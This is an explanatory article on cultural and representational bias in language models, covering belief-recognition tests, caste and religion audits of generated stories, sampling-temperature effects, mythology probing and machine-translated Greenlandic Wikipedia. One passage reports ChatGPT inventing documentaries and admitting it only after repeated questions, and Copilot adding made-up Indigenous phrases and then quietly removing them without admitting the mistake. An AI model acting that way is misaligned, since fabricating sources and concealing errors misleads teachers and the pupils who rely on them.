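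The newer models classified both true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time, according to Nature Asia, so this failure is not an inability to tell true from false. It also doesn't seem to be an inability to recognise a belief. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the task with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap between true and false claims was 28 points for "I believe" and 50 points for "I vaguely remember", but it reversed to −14 points for "I seriously doubt".

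They then added an instruction about fact-checking. Averaged over four phrases such as "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no instruction, 37.2% when the instruction required fact-checking and 80.7% when it forbade it. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models answer whether the claim is true when the question is whether the user believes it. The correct answer is always yes, so an instruction that simply made models more agreeable would also raise the score. But the models did make more errors when their reasoning checked the facts, answering correctly on 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it didn't.

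None of KaBLE's false sentences was a community's account of itself, so its results apply to such accounts only by inference. If a townsperson writes "I believe our ceremony marks the settling of debts", a model that has learned the funeral story may treat the statement as an error and correct it. Such corrections protect other users from myths, but here the model would be contradicting one of the few people who know the answer. KaBLE's third-person results suggest that the model might accept the claim more readily if it began "the people of the town believe", and the instruction not to check facts might also help.

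But a model could get a perfect score on KaBLE and still fail this user. KaBLE only requires it to confirm that the townsperson holds the belief, so it could still tell everyone else that the ceremony is a funeral. A townsperson who explains why their town carries a boat is giving evidence about the custom as well as reporting a belief, and KaBLE doesn't measure whether a model gives that evidence any weight. A model that agreed with every user would do no better, since it would accept the ethnographer's account just as readily.

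A model could instead try to work out who is speaking and what they are likely to know. James Zou, the KaBLE study's senior author, warns in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that a model which builds a picture of its user may rely on stereotypes. For a member of a small community, those stereotypes might come from the same outsiders' accounts that the user is trying to correct.

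## Majority culture in generated stories about Indian rituals

A set of generated stories can leave people out even when no single story is false, as in Rettberg and Wigers's study of 236 countries. If a hundred people ask for a story about a wedding in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and all of them get Hindu weddings, the stories leave out the Muslims who make up 19% of the state's population.

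Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, counted who appeared in 7,200 stories by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

### How the audit worked

The researchers asked the model for 500-word stories about a birth, wedding or death ritual in Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh. In half of the requests, they also told it to mention, "if and where relevant", the main participants' caste, the hereditary group that has long determined social rank in India.

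Each request came in three forms. In the plain form, the researchers asked for a story and cleared the model's memory each time. In the other two, they showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. They didn't specify what should vary, because the model would have changed the religion or caste if told to. With 100 stories for each combination, this gave 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 100 = 7,200 stories.

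The researchers then read and coded the stories by hand. Vedic chants or the name of a Hindu god marked a story as Hindu, and a mosque marked it as Muslim. About 8% had no clear religion, and the researchers generally left these out. For caste, they looked up each name in official lists, which recognise three disadvantaged groups: Scheduled Castes (who include Dalits, at the bottom of the hierarchy), Scheduled Tribes, and Other Backward Classes (a large group of middle castes). Everyone else belongs to the General castes. The researchers compared the results with 2011 census data.

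### Caste shares by state

The General castes appeared in the following percentages of stories. Each cell gives the plain request first, then "another", then "a different":

| State | Share of population | Births | Deaths | Weddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70 / 16 / 27 | 78 / 7 / 12 | 78 / 23 / 24 |
| Odisha | 15 | 50 / 11 / 27 | 39 / 9 / 3 | 51 / 15 / 18 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 / 12 / 27 | 28 / 12 / 16 | 54 / 29 / 30 |
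| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 / 73 / 65 | 77 / 23 / 23 | 84 / 39 / 42 |

The model favoured the General castes, which are a minority in all four states but have the most prestige and probably account for the most text. Plain requests also produced more words such as "respected" and "revered" in the death stories, and "opulent" and "regal" in the wedding stories.

Seth and colleagues conclude that requests for variety have limited and inconsistent effects. The effects were inconsistent, but on average they were large. Asking for "another" birth story barely changed the result in Uttar Pradesh, while in Rajasthan's death stories it cut the General castes from 78% to 7%, far below their share of the population. Across the twelve combinations of state and ritual, the General castes appeared in 61% of stories after a plain request, 22% after "another" and 26% after "a different", compared with an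 average of 17% of the population. A small change of wording was often enough to make GPT-4 Turbo write about other castes.

The Scheduled Castes, who make up about 20% of the population on average, gained less. Their share of stories rose from 6% or 7% to 15% after "another" and 13% after "a different". In Tamil Nadu, where they are 24% of the population, they never appeared in more than 11% of stories.

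Small differences between these figures mean little. Each percentage comes from only 100 stories, so chance alone could move it by up to about ten points. The significance tests also treat the stories as independent, although the model wrote each "another" story with the earlier ones in its context.

### Religion shares by state

Religion changed much less. These are the percentages of stories coded as Hindu, in the same order as before:

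| State | Share of population | Births | Deaths | Weddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 88 | 100 / 100 / 96 | 100 / 91 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 93 |
| Odisha | 94 | 100 / 79 / 85 | 83 / 46 / 3 | 97 / 90 / 94 |
| Tamil Nadu | 87 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 98 / 95 / 100 | 98 / 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

None of the wedding stories from Uttar Pradesh was coded as Muslim, whichever form the request took. If each wedding had a 19% chance of being Muslim, the probability of getting no Muslim weddings in 100 stories would be less than one in a billion.

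Caste may have shifted more than religion partly because the caste requests mentioned caste, which marked it as relevant, while the religion requests never mentioned religion.

Odisha is the exception. Even after a plain request, the Hindu share of its death stories was lower than the Hindu share of its population. When the prompt asked for "a different" story, 97% fell under "other", and many of these described tribal rituals. Some of this is because the researchers and the census used different categories. The researchers put explicitly tribal rituals under "other", but the census must count many tribal people as Hindus, since Scheduled Tribes make up 22% of Odisha's people and the census counts only 6% of the state as non-Hindu.

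### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and several generations of models have since replaced it. Seth and colleagues expected their results to hold for other models because most developers train on similar text. More recent studies of caste have measured other things, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit on the models of 2026.

In *Sima AIunty* (2026), five models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama, rated possible marriage partners. Ratings were lower for Dalit candidates and for pairs whose castes were further apart, while income made comparatively little difference. The differences between castes were largest for Gemini and fairly small for Qwen. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026) examined 1,536 images that Gemini made from Indian names and everyday themes such as food and worship, and found caste bias that did not depend only on surnames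 or explicit caste labels.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) comes closest to testing stories. It gave the same prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. No model chose a Dalit surname for "the most intelligent engineer in the office". When asked about a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble, whose surname is Dalit, Gemini described the founder of a sustainable packaging company who created opportunities for marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, which is upper-caste, the entrepreneur ran a health technology company backed by venture capital and appeared on several "30 Under 30" lists. Both women succeed, so counting who appears would miss the difference. The audit doesn't report how many times it ran each prompt, so these examples can't show how often the models answer this way.

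### How a lead in the text can grow

Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's output is "winner-take-all", meaning that a culture with even a slight advantage in the training text dominates almost completely. They point out that Muslims are 14% of India's population and that Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty of text about them, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain their absence from the stories.

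Models can learn about groups that they seldom write about unprompted. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Gemini classified people on Indian voter rolls by religion, and the resulting Hindu and Muslim shares were within half a percentage point of the census. A model that recognises Muslim names this well must have been trained on a lot of text containing them.

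One way for a lead to grow is through temperature, a setting that controls how a system picks from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, an option with probability p is chosen with probability

p^(1/T) / (the sum of the same quantity over all options)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 each one is squared and then rescaled, so a split of 80/20 becomes 0.64 to 0.04, or about 94/6. As T approaches zero, the system always picks the likeliest option. If the model has matched the frequencies in its training text, the effect on a single choice between two options is as follows:

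| Split in the text | Output at T = 1 | Output at T = 0.5 | Likeliest option only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 52/48 | 100/0 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 94/6 | 100/0 |

A small lead therefore produces near-total dominance only if the system almost always picks the likeliest option. If it favors likely options less strongly, near-total dominance requires a large initial lead.

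The researchers used the default temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so temperature can't explain the audit's results. The sharpening must have happened before sampling, or there was less of it than they suppose. They compared the stories with the census because OpenAI hasn't published the training text, and they acknowledge that the model probably reflects that text more closely than the census. If 98% of English-language writing about birth rituals in Uttar Pradesh concerns Hindu families, a model that matched those frequencies would produce the 98% they observed. The word "ritual" may also prompt stories about Hindu ceremonies more often than Muslim ones. Muslims can be well represented in a corpus overall but rare in the kind of text that a particular request resembles.

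### What post-training could do to variety

Post-training could increase a majority's share even at a temperature of 1. Suppose 80% of the stories feature Hindu weddings before post-training, and raters score those stories half a point higher on average. Using the same formula as for the river town, with the penalty β again at 0.5, their share rises to 92%. With a one-point difference, it rises to 97%.

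The raters need not be hostile to Muslims for this to happen. They might just prefer whatever seems typical. Suppose the reward for a kind of story is c × log p, where p is its probability after pretraining. Its new probability is then proportional to

p^(1 + c/β)

When c equals β, the exponent is 2, so post-training has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 and turns 80/20 into 94/6. Because the change is now part of the model, sampling at a temperature of 1 no longer undoes it.

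Rating stories one or two at a time also does not reward variety. A rater who sees a good story about a Brahmin family cannot know that most of the model's other stories were about General-caste families too. To reward variety, developers would have to score whole sets of stories.

It is unknown whether this happened to GPT-4 Turbo, because Seth and colleagues could test only the finished model. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which shows that post-training can distort a model's probabilities, but this was measured on multiple-choice questions, not stories. The most direct check would be to compare one model's responses to the same requests before and after post-training.

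### Four models and 300 writing systems

If much of the problem comes from how models generate text, diversifying the training text may not be enough, and Seth and colleagues call for changes in how models work. Fukui (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, arguing that models misdescribe minority writing systems because of what people have written about those systems, so no developer can solve the problem by redesigning a single model.

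Fukui asked four models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it runs from right to left. The models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%, measured against a database Fukui had built earlier.

The models tended to make errors on the same features. For each of the ten features, Fukui compared a model's rates of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers with the rates expected from guessing based on the feature's overall frequency. The differences were strongly correlated between pairs of models, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.98. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced only five or six such cases. However, hard questions can mislead several models even without a shared bias.

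In 137 of the 172 cases, the models gave a script a feature that it lacks according to the database. In 75 of these, the feature was "used for religion". Fukui attributes this to the web having many descriptions of minority scripts as sacred and few of their use in letters, accounts or government. Missionaries, scholars and travel writers produced much of this text, so the models repeat what outsiders found interesting. The river town's funeral story spread in a similar way.

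However, some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would mark all four models wrong for giving the same correct answer. Fukui marks the Thaana script of the Maldives and the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as not used for religion because religion was not their primary use. But people copied Buddhist scriptures in Mongolian and Manchu, and Fukui accepts that another coder could reasonably have marked both as used for religion. The shared errors also include the answer that Arabic script uses diacritics, which it does, to mark short vowels.

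Leaving out the religion question lowers the number of shared errors to 97, 62 of which add a feature, and the models' wrong "yes" answers still correlate at 0.87 on average. This removes the most disputed feature but does not correct any mistakes in the other nine. A language model also helped code the database. Specialists could show how many of the 172 errors are real by recoding it without seeing the models' answers.

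Fukui also proposes a longer historical chain, in which imperial conquest reduced the number of people using a script, which reduced the amount of web text in it, which made its tokenisation less efficient. Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalaya, needs 31.7 times as many tokens per character as English, so its users pay far more for the same service. Fukui describes the analysis as suggestive. It covers only 45 scripts, and the most cautious confidence interval for the whole chain includes zero.

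### Can both explanations be right?

The written record and the output process can both be responsible. The text largely determines which answer is most likely, while post-training and sampling can determine how much more likely it ends up being than the others.

Fukui's experiment can't separate the two. It used a temperature of zero wherever possible, so each model gave its most likely answer. A model that assigned a 55% probability to a script being religious would have answered "yes" every time. Four models that slightly favored "yes" would give the same answers as four that strongly favored it. The companies may also post-train their models in similar ways, so a shared error may not come entirely from shared text.

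The GPT-4 Turbo audit has the reverse problem, because it measured the output in detail without knowing the split in the text.

The benefit of more diverse data depends on the amount of sharpening. Suppose developers add enough accounts of Muslim weddings to change the split in the training text from 80/20 to 60/40. At a temperature of 0.5, or after post-training with the same effect, the Muslim share of the output rises from 6% to 31%. If the system always picks the likeliest option, that share stays at zero. The warning that more diverse data may not be enough is therefore correct for extreme sharpening, but new text can make a large difference when sharpening is milder.

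Changing how a model chooses its output wouldn't correct a false description. A model that sampled perfectly from the text about Thaana would still repeat whatever outsiders had written. More random sampling helps when a request has many good answers, such as one for a wedding story, but it mostly produces a wider range of mistakes when a question has one right answer.

Researchers could measure both effects in a model with public training text. They would count the Hindu and Muslim weddings in the text most similar to the request, then sample stories before and after post-training. No such study appears to exist for religion or caste.

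### Unrepresentative stories and false ones

Comparing a set of stories with a census shows which groups are missing, but fiction doesn't have to match the census. Marriages between the broad caste groups account for between 2% and 14% of real marriages in the four states, but for more than half of the weddings in GPT-4 Turbo's "another" stories. Seth and colleagues found that this was roughly the rate expected if the model had picked the bride's and groom's castes independently. Many readers might welcome stories in which families accept such a marriage, but the stories would badly mislead anyone who used them to learn how people in Rajasthan marry.

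Some of the stories did contain factual errors. One placed the "Dashkumar" caste in a village in Uttar Pradesh, but the researchers could not find that caste in any official list or on the web. They found invented caste names in 18.2% of stories from Odisha, compared with 2% to 5% in the other states, and 96 of Odisha's stories named a ritual that apparently doesn't exist. Stories about tribal life there often used "tribal" without naming a tribe. Requests for variety may have led the models to invent names where they would otherwise have given none, but the published figures don't separate the invented names by type of request.

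*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) examined errors in stories by newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the study, 108 people from 71 places in India read 540 stories set in their own regions and marked any misrepresentations. They found at least one problem in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story. These figures include clichés and bad spelling, so they aren't rates of factual error. Cultural and factual errors were more common in stories set in small towns and villages than in big cities.

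A test that only counts errors can favour a vaguer model, because its stories contain less to get wrong. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story, at 3.5, but also the fewest culturally specific details, such as dishes, clothes and customs, at about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 problems and about 87 such details per story, and it misrepresented a smaller share of them (4.5%, against 8.6% for Llama).

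An Australian test found mistakes that could do more direct harm. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for teaching material on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander subjects. They requested a Welcome to Country, which only an elder can give. ChatGPT praised the request and offered guidance for an Acknowledgement of Country, a different kind of statement, but called it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference, then added phrases it had made up in an Indigenous language. When the researchers objected, Copilot removed the phrases without admitting the mistake.

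For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that don't exist and suggested ways to find them. It took repeated questions to get a response acknowledging that they were invented. One of the two systems also suggested that pupils write as an Indigenous person living through the war, with an instruction to "emphasise empathy". The article doesn't report how often any of this happened.

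A teacher could discover the false documentaries with a quick search. The writing exercise contains no false statement, but Alterator and colleagues object to it because it could lead to racist portrayals and hurt Indigenous pupils in the class. Recognising these risks takes knowledge that many teachers who turn to a chatbot for help feel they lack.

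## Myths that models can recognise but do not name

A story request has many good answers, so a group may be missing from a model's stories even though the model has learned a lot about it. Questions about mythology are a stricter test because they often have one expected answer. If a model gives the wrong name, researchers can look for signs that it had learned the right one.

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) ran this test on 18 open models with about 1 to 34 billion parameters. They took 27 roles, such as sun god and smith of the gods, from Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a catalogue of recurring elements in the world's tales. They recorded who fills each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian.

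### From Zeus to Ukko

The study used four instruments:

- A probe predicts from a model's activations which of the ten cultures a name belongs to.
- The logit lens converts each layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, to show how early the right name becomes likely.
- Activation patching copies activations from a question about one culture into the same question about another, to see where in the network this changes which name the model prefers.
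- Free generation puts the question to the model and compares its answer with the expected name.

For the sky god, the expected names include Zeus in Greek mythology and Ukko in Finnish. To test the probe on Ukko, the researchers gave the model a sentence saying that Ukko embodies the role, without mentioning Finland, and the probe had to output "Finnish". In free generation, they asked the model to name the Finnish figure in five wordings and required at least three right answers. In a multiple-choice version, they listed the figure who fills the role in each of the ten traditions and asked for the Finnish one.

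Random guessing would score about 10% on the probe's task and the multiple-choice questions. The results were as follows:

| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model chooses the right name | Model produces the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

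Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the differences between cultures but lose this information when answering. In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the culture but the model gave a wrong name. This happened for 65% of items on average. If this reading is right, further pretraining on text from neglected cultures would help less than better prompting, retrieval or training on cultural questions.

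The other two instruments show where in the network a model picks a name. In every model, the right name became the most likely next token for at least 5% of items only in the last 12% of layers. Patching had its greatest effect in the last quarter of layers. But a model has to pick a next token by the final layer whether or not it has learned the answer, so a late choice doesn't show that the right name was available earlier.

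### Recognising a Finnish name

The probe had an easier task than the model, because the researchers gave it activations from a sentence that already contained the name. Someone who has never read the *Kalevala*, Finland's national epic, might guess that Väinämöinen is Finnish without knowing what he does. A simple classifier that used only the spelling of the names identified the culture 60% of the time. The probes beat it by 19 points on average, so the activations carry more information than spelling alone. However, the probe for the smallest Gemma model scored within chance variation of that baseline.

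The 65% figure also depends heavily on the two averages. If a probe succeeds on 79% of items and a model answers 26% correctly, the probe must succeed where the model fails on at least 53% of items, whatever the two tests measure.

The multiple-choice version is a better comparison because the model itself has to answer. It shows that part of the gap comes from the format, and that models can often connect a culture with a name they fail to produce. But the options for the sky god include only one Finnish figure, so a model could choose Ukko because the name looks Finnish, without having learned that he is the sky god. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions had a similar weakness. A harder test would offer Ukko alongside Tuoni, the lord of the Finnish underworld, and Ilmarinen, the smith.

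The options also clarify questions that are otherwise ambiguous. The paper describes one role as "the supreme sky god", but its list of answers labels that role "Thunder-god's weapon (thunderbolt, hammer, axe)". The expected Norse answer is Thor, so if the questions used this label, a model that named Thor's hammer, Mjölnir, would have been marked wrong. The expected Indian answer, however, is the vajra, a weapon rather than a god. For another role, "Transformation: man to bird", the expected Greek answer is Ceyx. Models almost never produced the expected names for this role, and Chelombitko and colleagues note that success depended largely on how strongly popular reference works link a role to one figure.

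Some of the 41-point gap between choosing and producing a name therefore probably comes from unclear questions. The rest could come from names that the models had learned but failed to recall, or names they recognised only as belonging to a culture.

Pardasani and Singh (2026) found a similar gap with clearer questions in *Recognized but Not Produced*, a study of family terms. They asked models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil or Korean to relatives such as "father's elder brother". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used an accepted term in 36% of its messages but chose the right one from four options 91% of the time. They do not treat the higher score as proof that the model had learned the terms, because the options displayed the terms and the model did not have to spell them. Llama 3.3 wrote none of its 162 Korean messages in Korean script, so all of them failed.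 The best model, GLM-5.1, produced an accepted term 72% of the time, so the difficulty varies a great deal between models.

### Do the models fall back on Greek and Roman names?

Chelombitko and colleagues also argue that models replace the names of less prominent traditions with those of dominant ones. Their main evidence comes from the Roman multiple-choice questions, where models chose the Greek figure with the same role in 49% of their errors. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong options, that share would have been about 11%.

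Five of the 27 Roman answers are identical to the Greek ones: Apollo, Prometheus, Deucalion, Orpheus and Semele. The paper doesn't explain how it scored these. A typical model got about 11 Roman questions wrong and chose the Greek figure in five or six of them. If choosing the Greek copy of an identical name counted as an error, these five questions could account for about half of those Greek choices for a model that picked between the copies at random, and nearly all of them for a model that always picked the Greek copy. Rome also borrowed much of its mythology from Greece, so confusion between the two is weak evidence that models replace Ukko with Zeus.

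The freely generated answers fit the claim poorly. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. This measure misses some agreement, since one answer might begin with "Ukko" and another with "The god Ukko", but a model that always fell back on Zeus would have scored far higher. Chelombitko and colleagues describe the typical wrong answers as refusals, hedges or other figures from the right tradition. This differs from the winner-take-all pattern that Seth and colleagues proposed for stories.

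The Hindi family terms are a clearer case of one answer displacing another. GPT-OSS-120B addressed a maternal grandmother with the word for a father's mother, and across five matched pairs of relatives it scored 90 points higher on the father's side than on the mother's. In Korean it scored slightly higher on the mother's side, so even this model has no general preference for paternal terms.

### Written canons and living cultures

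Nine of the ten traditions have long-studied epics, chronicles or sacred texts, and Ukrainian mythology has medieval chronicles and a large ethnographic literature, so a model has had many chances to learn a name like Ukko. The study left out sub-Saharan African, Native American, Polynesian, Aboriginal Australian and Arctic traditions because the researchers could not check enough sources for each answer. They expect their main result to hold for those traditions too, but call it a conjecture that it extends beyond folklore. When a small community passes on its stories mainly by speech, a wrong answer about them may just mean that the model never encountered the right one.

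In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models on a living culture with strong oral traditions. The culture is not small, since about 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The researchers wrote 296 questions from community sources, such as what a family understands when a kola nut breaks into five parts, and native speakers checked every one. With four options in English, Llama 3.3 answered 99.0% correctly. Models also wrote explanations for 59 of the questions without seeing any options, and a native speaker judged these explanations. Most models' explanations showed a severe lack of cultural knowledge, even in English.

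A model can choose the right answer but fail to explain it because the choice was easy. The wrong options included Western customs and generalisations about Africa, which a model could rule out without knowing much about the Igbo. Uzor and colleagues interpret the high scores as pattern-matching, whereas Chelombitko and colleagues interpret a similar gap as knowledge that models have but do not express. Both could be right about their own material, since far more people have written about Greek gods than about the meaning of a broken kola nut.

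### Asking in the culture's own language

Chelombitko and colleagues also asked their questions in a modern language associated with each tradition, such as Finnish for Finnish myths, Italian for Roman ones and Arabic for Egyptian ones. Scores were slightly higher in English on average, but the difference varied by tradition. English scored 24 points higher for Greek myths and 18 higher for Egyptian ones, while Finnish scored 6 points higher for Finnish myths and Chinese 7 higher for Chinese ones.

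The researchers suggest that each tradition is easiest to recall in the language in which people mostly write about it. The evidence for this is weak in the Finnish and Chinese cases. As a control, the researchers asked about Mesopotamian myths using two sets of English wordings, and the scores differed by 4 points. The large Greek gap may also come partly from the scoring. Zeus is usually called Dias in Modern Greek, but the answer list uses the ancient form, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong.

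A model's success on an item was more consistent between two wordings in the same language (a correlation of 0.57) than between wordings in different languages (0.29). Chelombitko and colleagues take this as evidence that the language of the question affects which names a model can retrieve. But a model that reads Finnish badly could show the same pattern, because it would fail all the Finnish wordings.

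*The Masked Advantage* (2026) proposes a way to separate skill in a language from access to knowledge through it. It compares a model's ability in the local language and in English on two sets of questions, one about the local culture and one that needs no local knowledge:

knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

Suppose a model scores 20 points lower in Finnish than in English on general questions, but only 5 points lower on questions about Finland. It still answers both kinds of question better in English, but after adjusting for the model's weaker Finnish, Finnish has a 15-point advantage in knowledge about Finland.

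A model's skill in a language can greatly affect its score. When Uzor and colleagues asked their multiple-choice questions in Igbo, Llama 3.3's score fell from 99.0% to 46.1%, while that of AfriqueQwen, a model trained for African languages, fell from 99.5% to 74.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 1.1 points. In most models' written explanations, the quality of the language was worse in Igbo than in English, but the cultural knowledge was not significantly worse. Only Gemini showed more cultural knowledge when asked in Igbo.

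*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often did better on facts about China, India and Japan than on facts about Germany or Spain, even though they were weaker in non-Western languages.

### Who invented the radio?

The language of a question has a clearer effect on answers about disputed inventions. Italians credit the radio to Guglielmo Marconi, while Russians credit Alexander Popov. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 such disputes in 12 languages. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others gave two candidates to choose from. Two language models then recorded which claimants appeared in each of the 75,896 answers, and agreed 98.4% of the time.

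The researchers linked each claimant to a language and compared how often answers in that language and in the others mentioned the claimant. They also counted up to eight kinds of national commemoration, such as a holiday, banknote, stamp or statue:

| Claimant | Associated language | Mentioned when asked in it | Mentioned in other languages | Kinds of commemoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% | 8 |
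| Bi Sheng (movable type) | Chinese | 98% | 79% | 5 |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | 6 |
| Choe Yun-ui (movable type) | Korean | 71% | 59% | 0 |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% | 6 |
| Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% | 3 |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% | 8 |

Asking in the associated language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.8, after adjustment for factors such as answer length. This would raise a 50% chance of being mentioned to 64%. The average rise was only 6.3 percentage points, partly because nearly every answer already mentioned the most famous claimants.

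An answer can mention Popov and still favour Marconi. Most answers were fairly balanced. About 60% treated the invention as disputed, 35% named a main inventor but acknowledged a rival or some disagreement, and fewer than 5% presented one person as the undisputed inventor. One-sided answers were most common for insulin, at 24%, where the English-language claimant Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Asking in Romanian did not make the answers more favourable to Paulescu.

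National commemoration explains some of the pattern. The language effect was stronger for claimants with more commemoration, though this result was barely statistically significant. When a question offered two candidates, commemoration also predicted which of the less prominent claimants appeared in the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But there were only about ten such claimants, and some don't fit. Choe Yun-ui has no personal commemoration but still benefited in Korean, while Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish claimant to the discovery of oxygen, has five kinds but gained nothing in Swedish. Guey and colleagues therefore treat commemoration as one sign of how much a country writes about its claimants. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language did not explain the effect, but one article is a crude measure of how much is written about someone in that language.

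Frequency matching could make a model's answer depend on the language of the question. Suppose the river town has its own language. Outsiders describe the boat ceremony as a funeral in 80 English documents, while the townspeople explain it as a settling of debts in 5 English documents and 15 in their own language. For a question in English, the ideal predictor gives the debts explanation a probability of 5 in 85, or about 6%. For a question in the town's language, it gives 100%. If someone then translated 15 of the funeral accounts into the town's language, that figure would fall to 50%. Real models carry some information across languages, so the contrast would be less extreme.

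The town would need enough text in its language for a model to learn from. Guey and colleagues tested only languages with many speakers and an established written culture, nine of them European.

### What better prompting could recover

Some of the missing names appear if users ask often enough. In 12 of the mythology models, ten English wordings produced the right name at least once for 45% of items, but in six or more answers for only 17%. Replacing five of the English wordings with native-language ones raised the 45% to 50%. The models had therefore learned many names that they gave only occasionally, though a model that keeps naming Finnish gods will also eventually name Ukko by chance. Users still have to know which answer is right, because a majority vote would discard most of these names.

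Letting a model reason before it answers may help more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had learned but could not recall directly. The gains were greatest in difficult cases, such as rare facts. The mythology study turned reasoning off in the models that use it by default, so it may underestimate what they can produce.

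Naming candidates in the question also makes models less likely to leave out rivals. In the study of inventions, 11.2% of answers to open questions left out every rival, compared with 3.1% when the question named two candidates. But a person who can name Popov already has the information that others would miss. Naming someone may also lead a model to discuss them whether or not their claim has merit.

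A visitor to the river town could ask the model what reasons the townspeople give for the ceremony, or ask in the town's language. Either might bring out the minority account, because the training corpus includes 20 documents that contain it. Neither would help if the townspeople's documents were missing from the corpus, or if the local-language text had been translated from the guidebooks. If nobody has written down the meaning of a creek's name, asking ten times in two languages will only produce more guesses.

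## Greenlandic Wikipedia and machine-made text in small languages

In the river town, a model asked in the local language gave the townspeople's explanation because only they had written in that language. Translation software now lets anyone publish in a language they can't read, and outsiders did this for years on Greenlandic Wikipedia. About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic, but very few of them contributed.

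### How the Greenlandic edition closed

Wikipedia has more than 300 active language editions, each with its own articles and editors, according to DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written most of the Greenlandic edition, largely with machine translation. In the closing comment on *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the user MF-W, a member of Wikipedia's Language Committee, counted only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades. The machine-made text first came from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. Most articles were short or unintelligible.

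Kenneth Wehr, the only active administrator, had academic expertise in Greenlandic. He looked for machine-made nonsense and deleted it, but almost nobody wrote anything to replace it. He asked for the edition to be closed, and the committee agreed on 12 September 2025. MF-W cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users and a seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland.

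DW describes a site flooded with faulty AI content, which some commenters called a "doom spiral". MF-W's comment suggests a slower decline, in which the edition barely grew in the last five years and never had a viable community. The shortage of Greenlandic writers existed before machine translation made the edition harmful.

Better software would not have solved that problem, because even a flawless translation of an English article about Greenland is still an outsider's account. A reader might expect an article in Greenlandic to be written from a local perspective.

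### Estimates for Inuktitut and four African languages

MIT Technology Review audited the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. It also reported that volunteers who work on the editions in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

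The Inuktitut figure counts a long page even if a person wrote most of it, while the African figure covers whole articles and relies on the judgement of people who know the editions well but may not have counted. Neither figure measures the share of words that came from a machine, which matters more for training. They do show that the problem was not unique to Greenlandic.

### From a bad translation to the next model

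Many people fear that such pages will make future models worse, which will in turn produce worse pages. The loop has four steps:

1. Someone who doesn't speak the language translates an article with software and publishes it, errors included.
2. A developer collects the page and adds it to a training corpus.
3. A model learns the errors along with the correct text.
4. Someone uses that model to write more pages.

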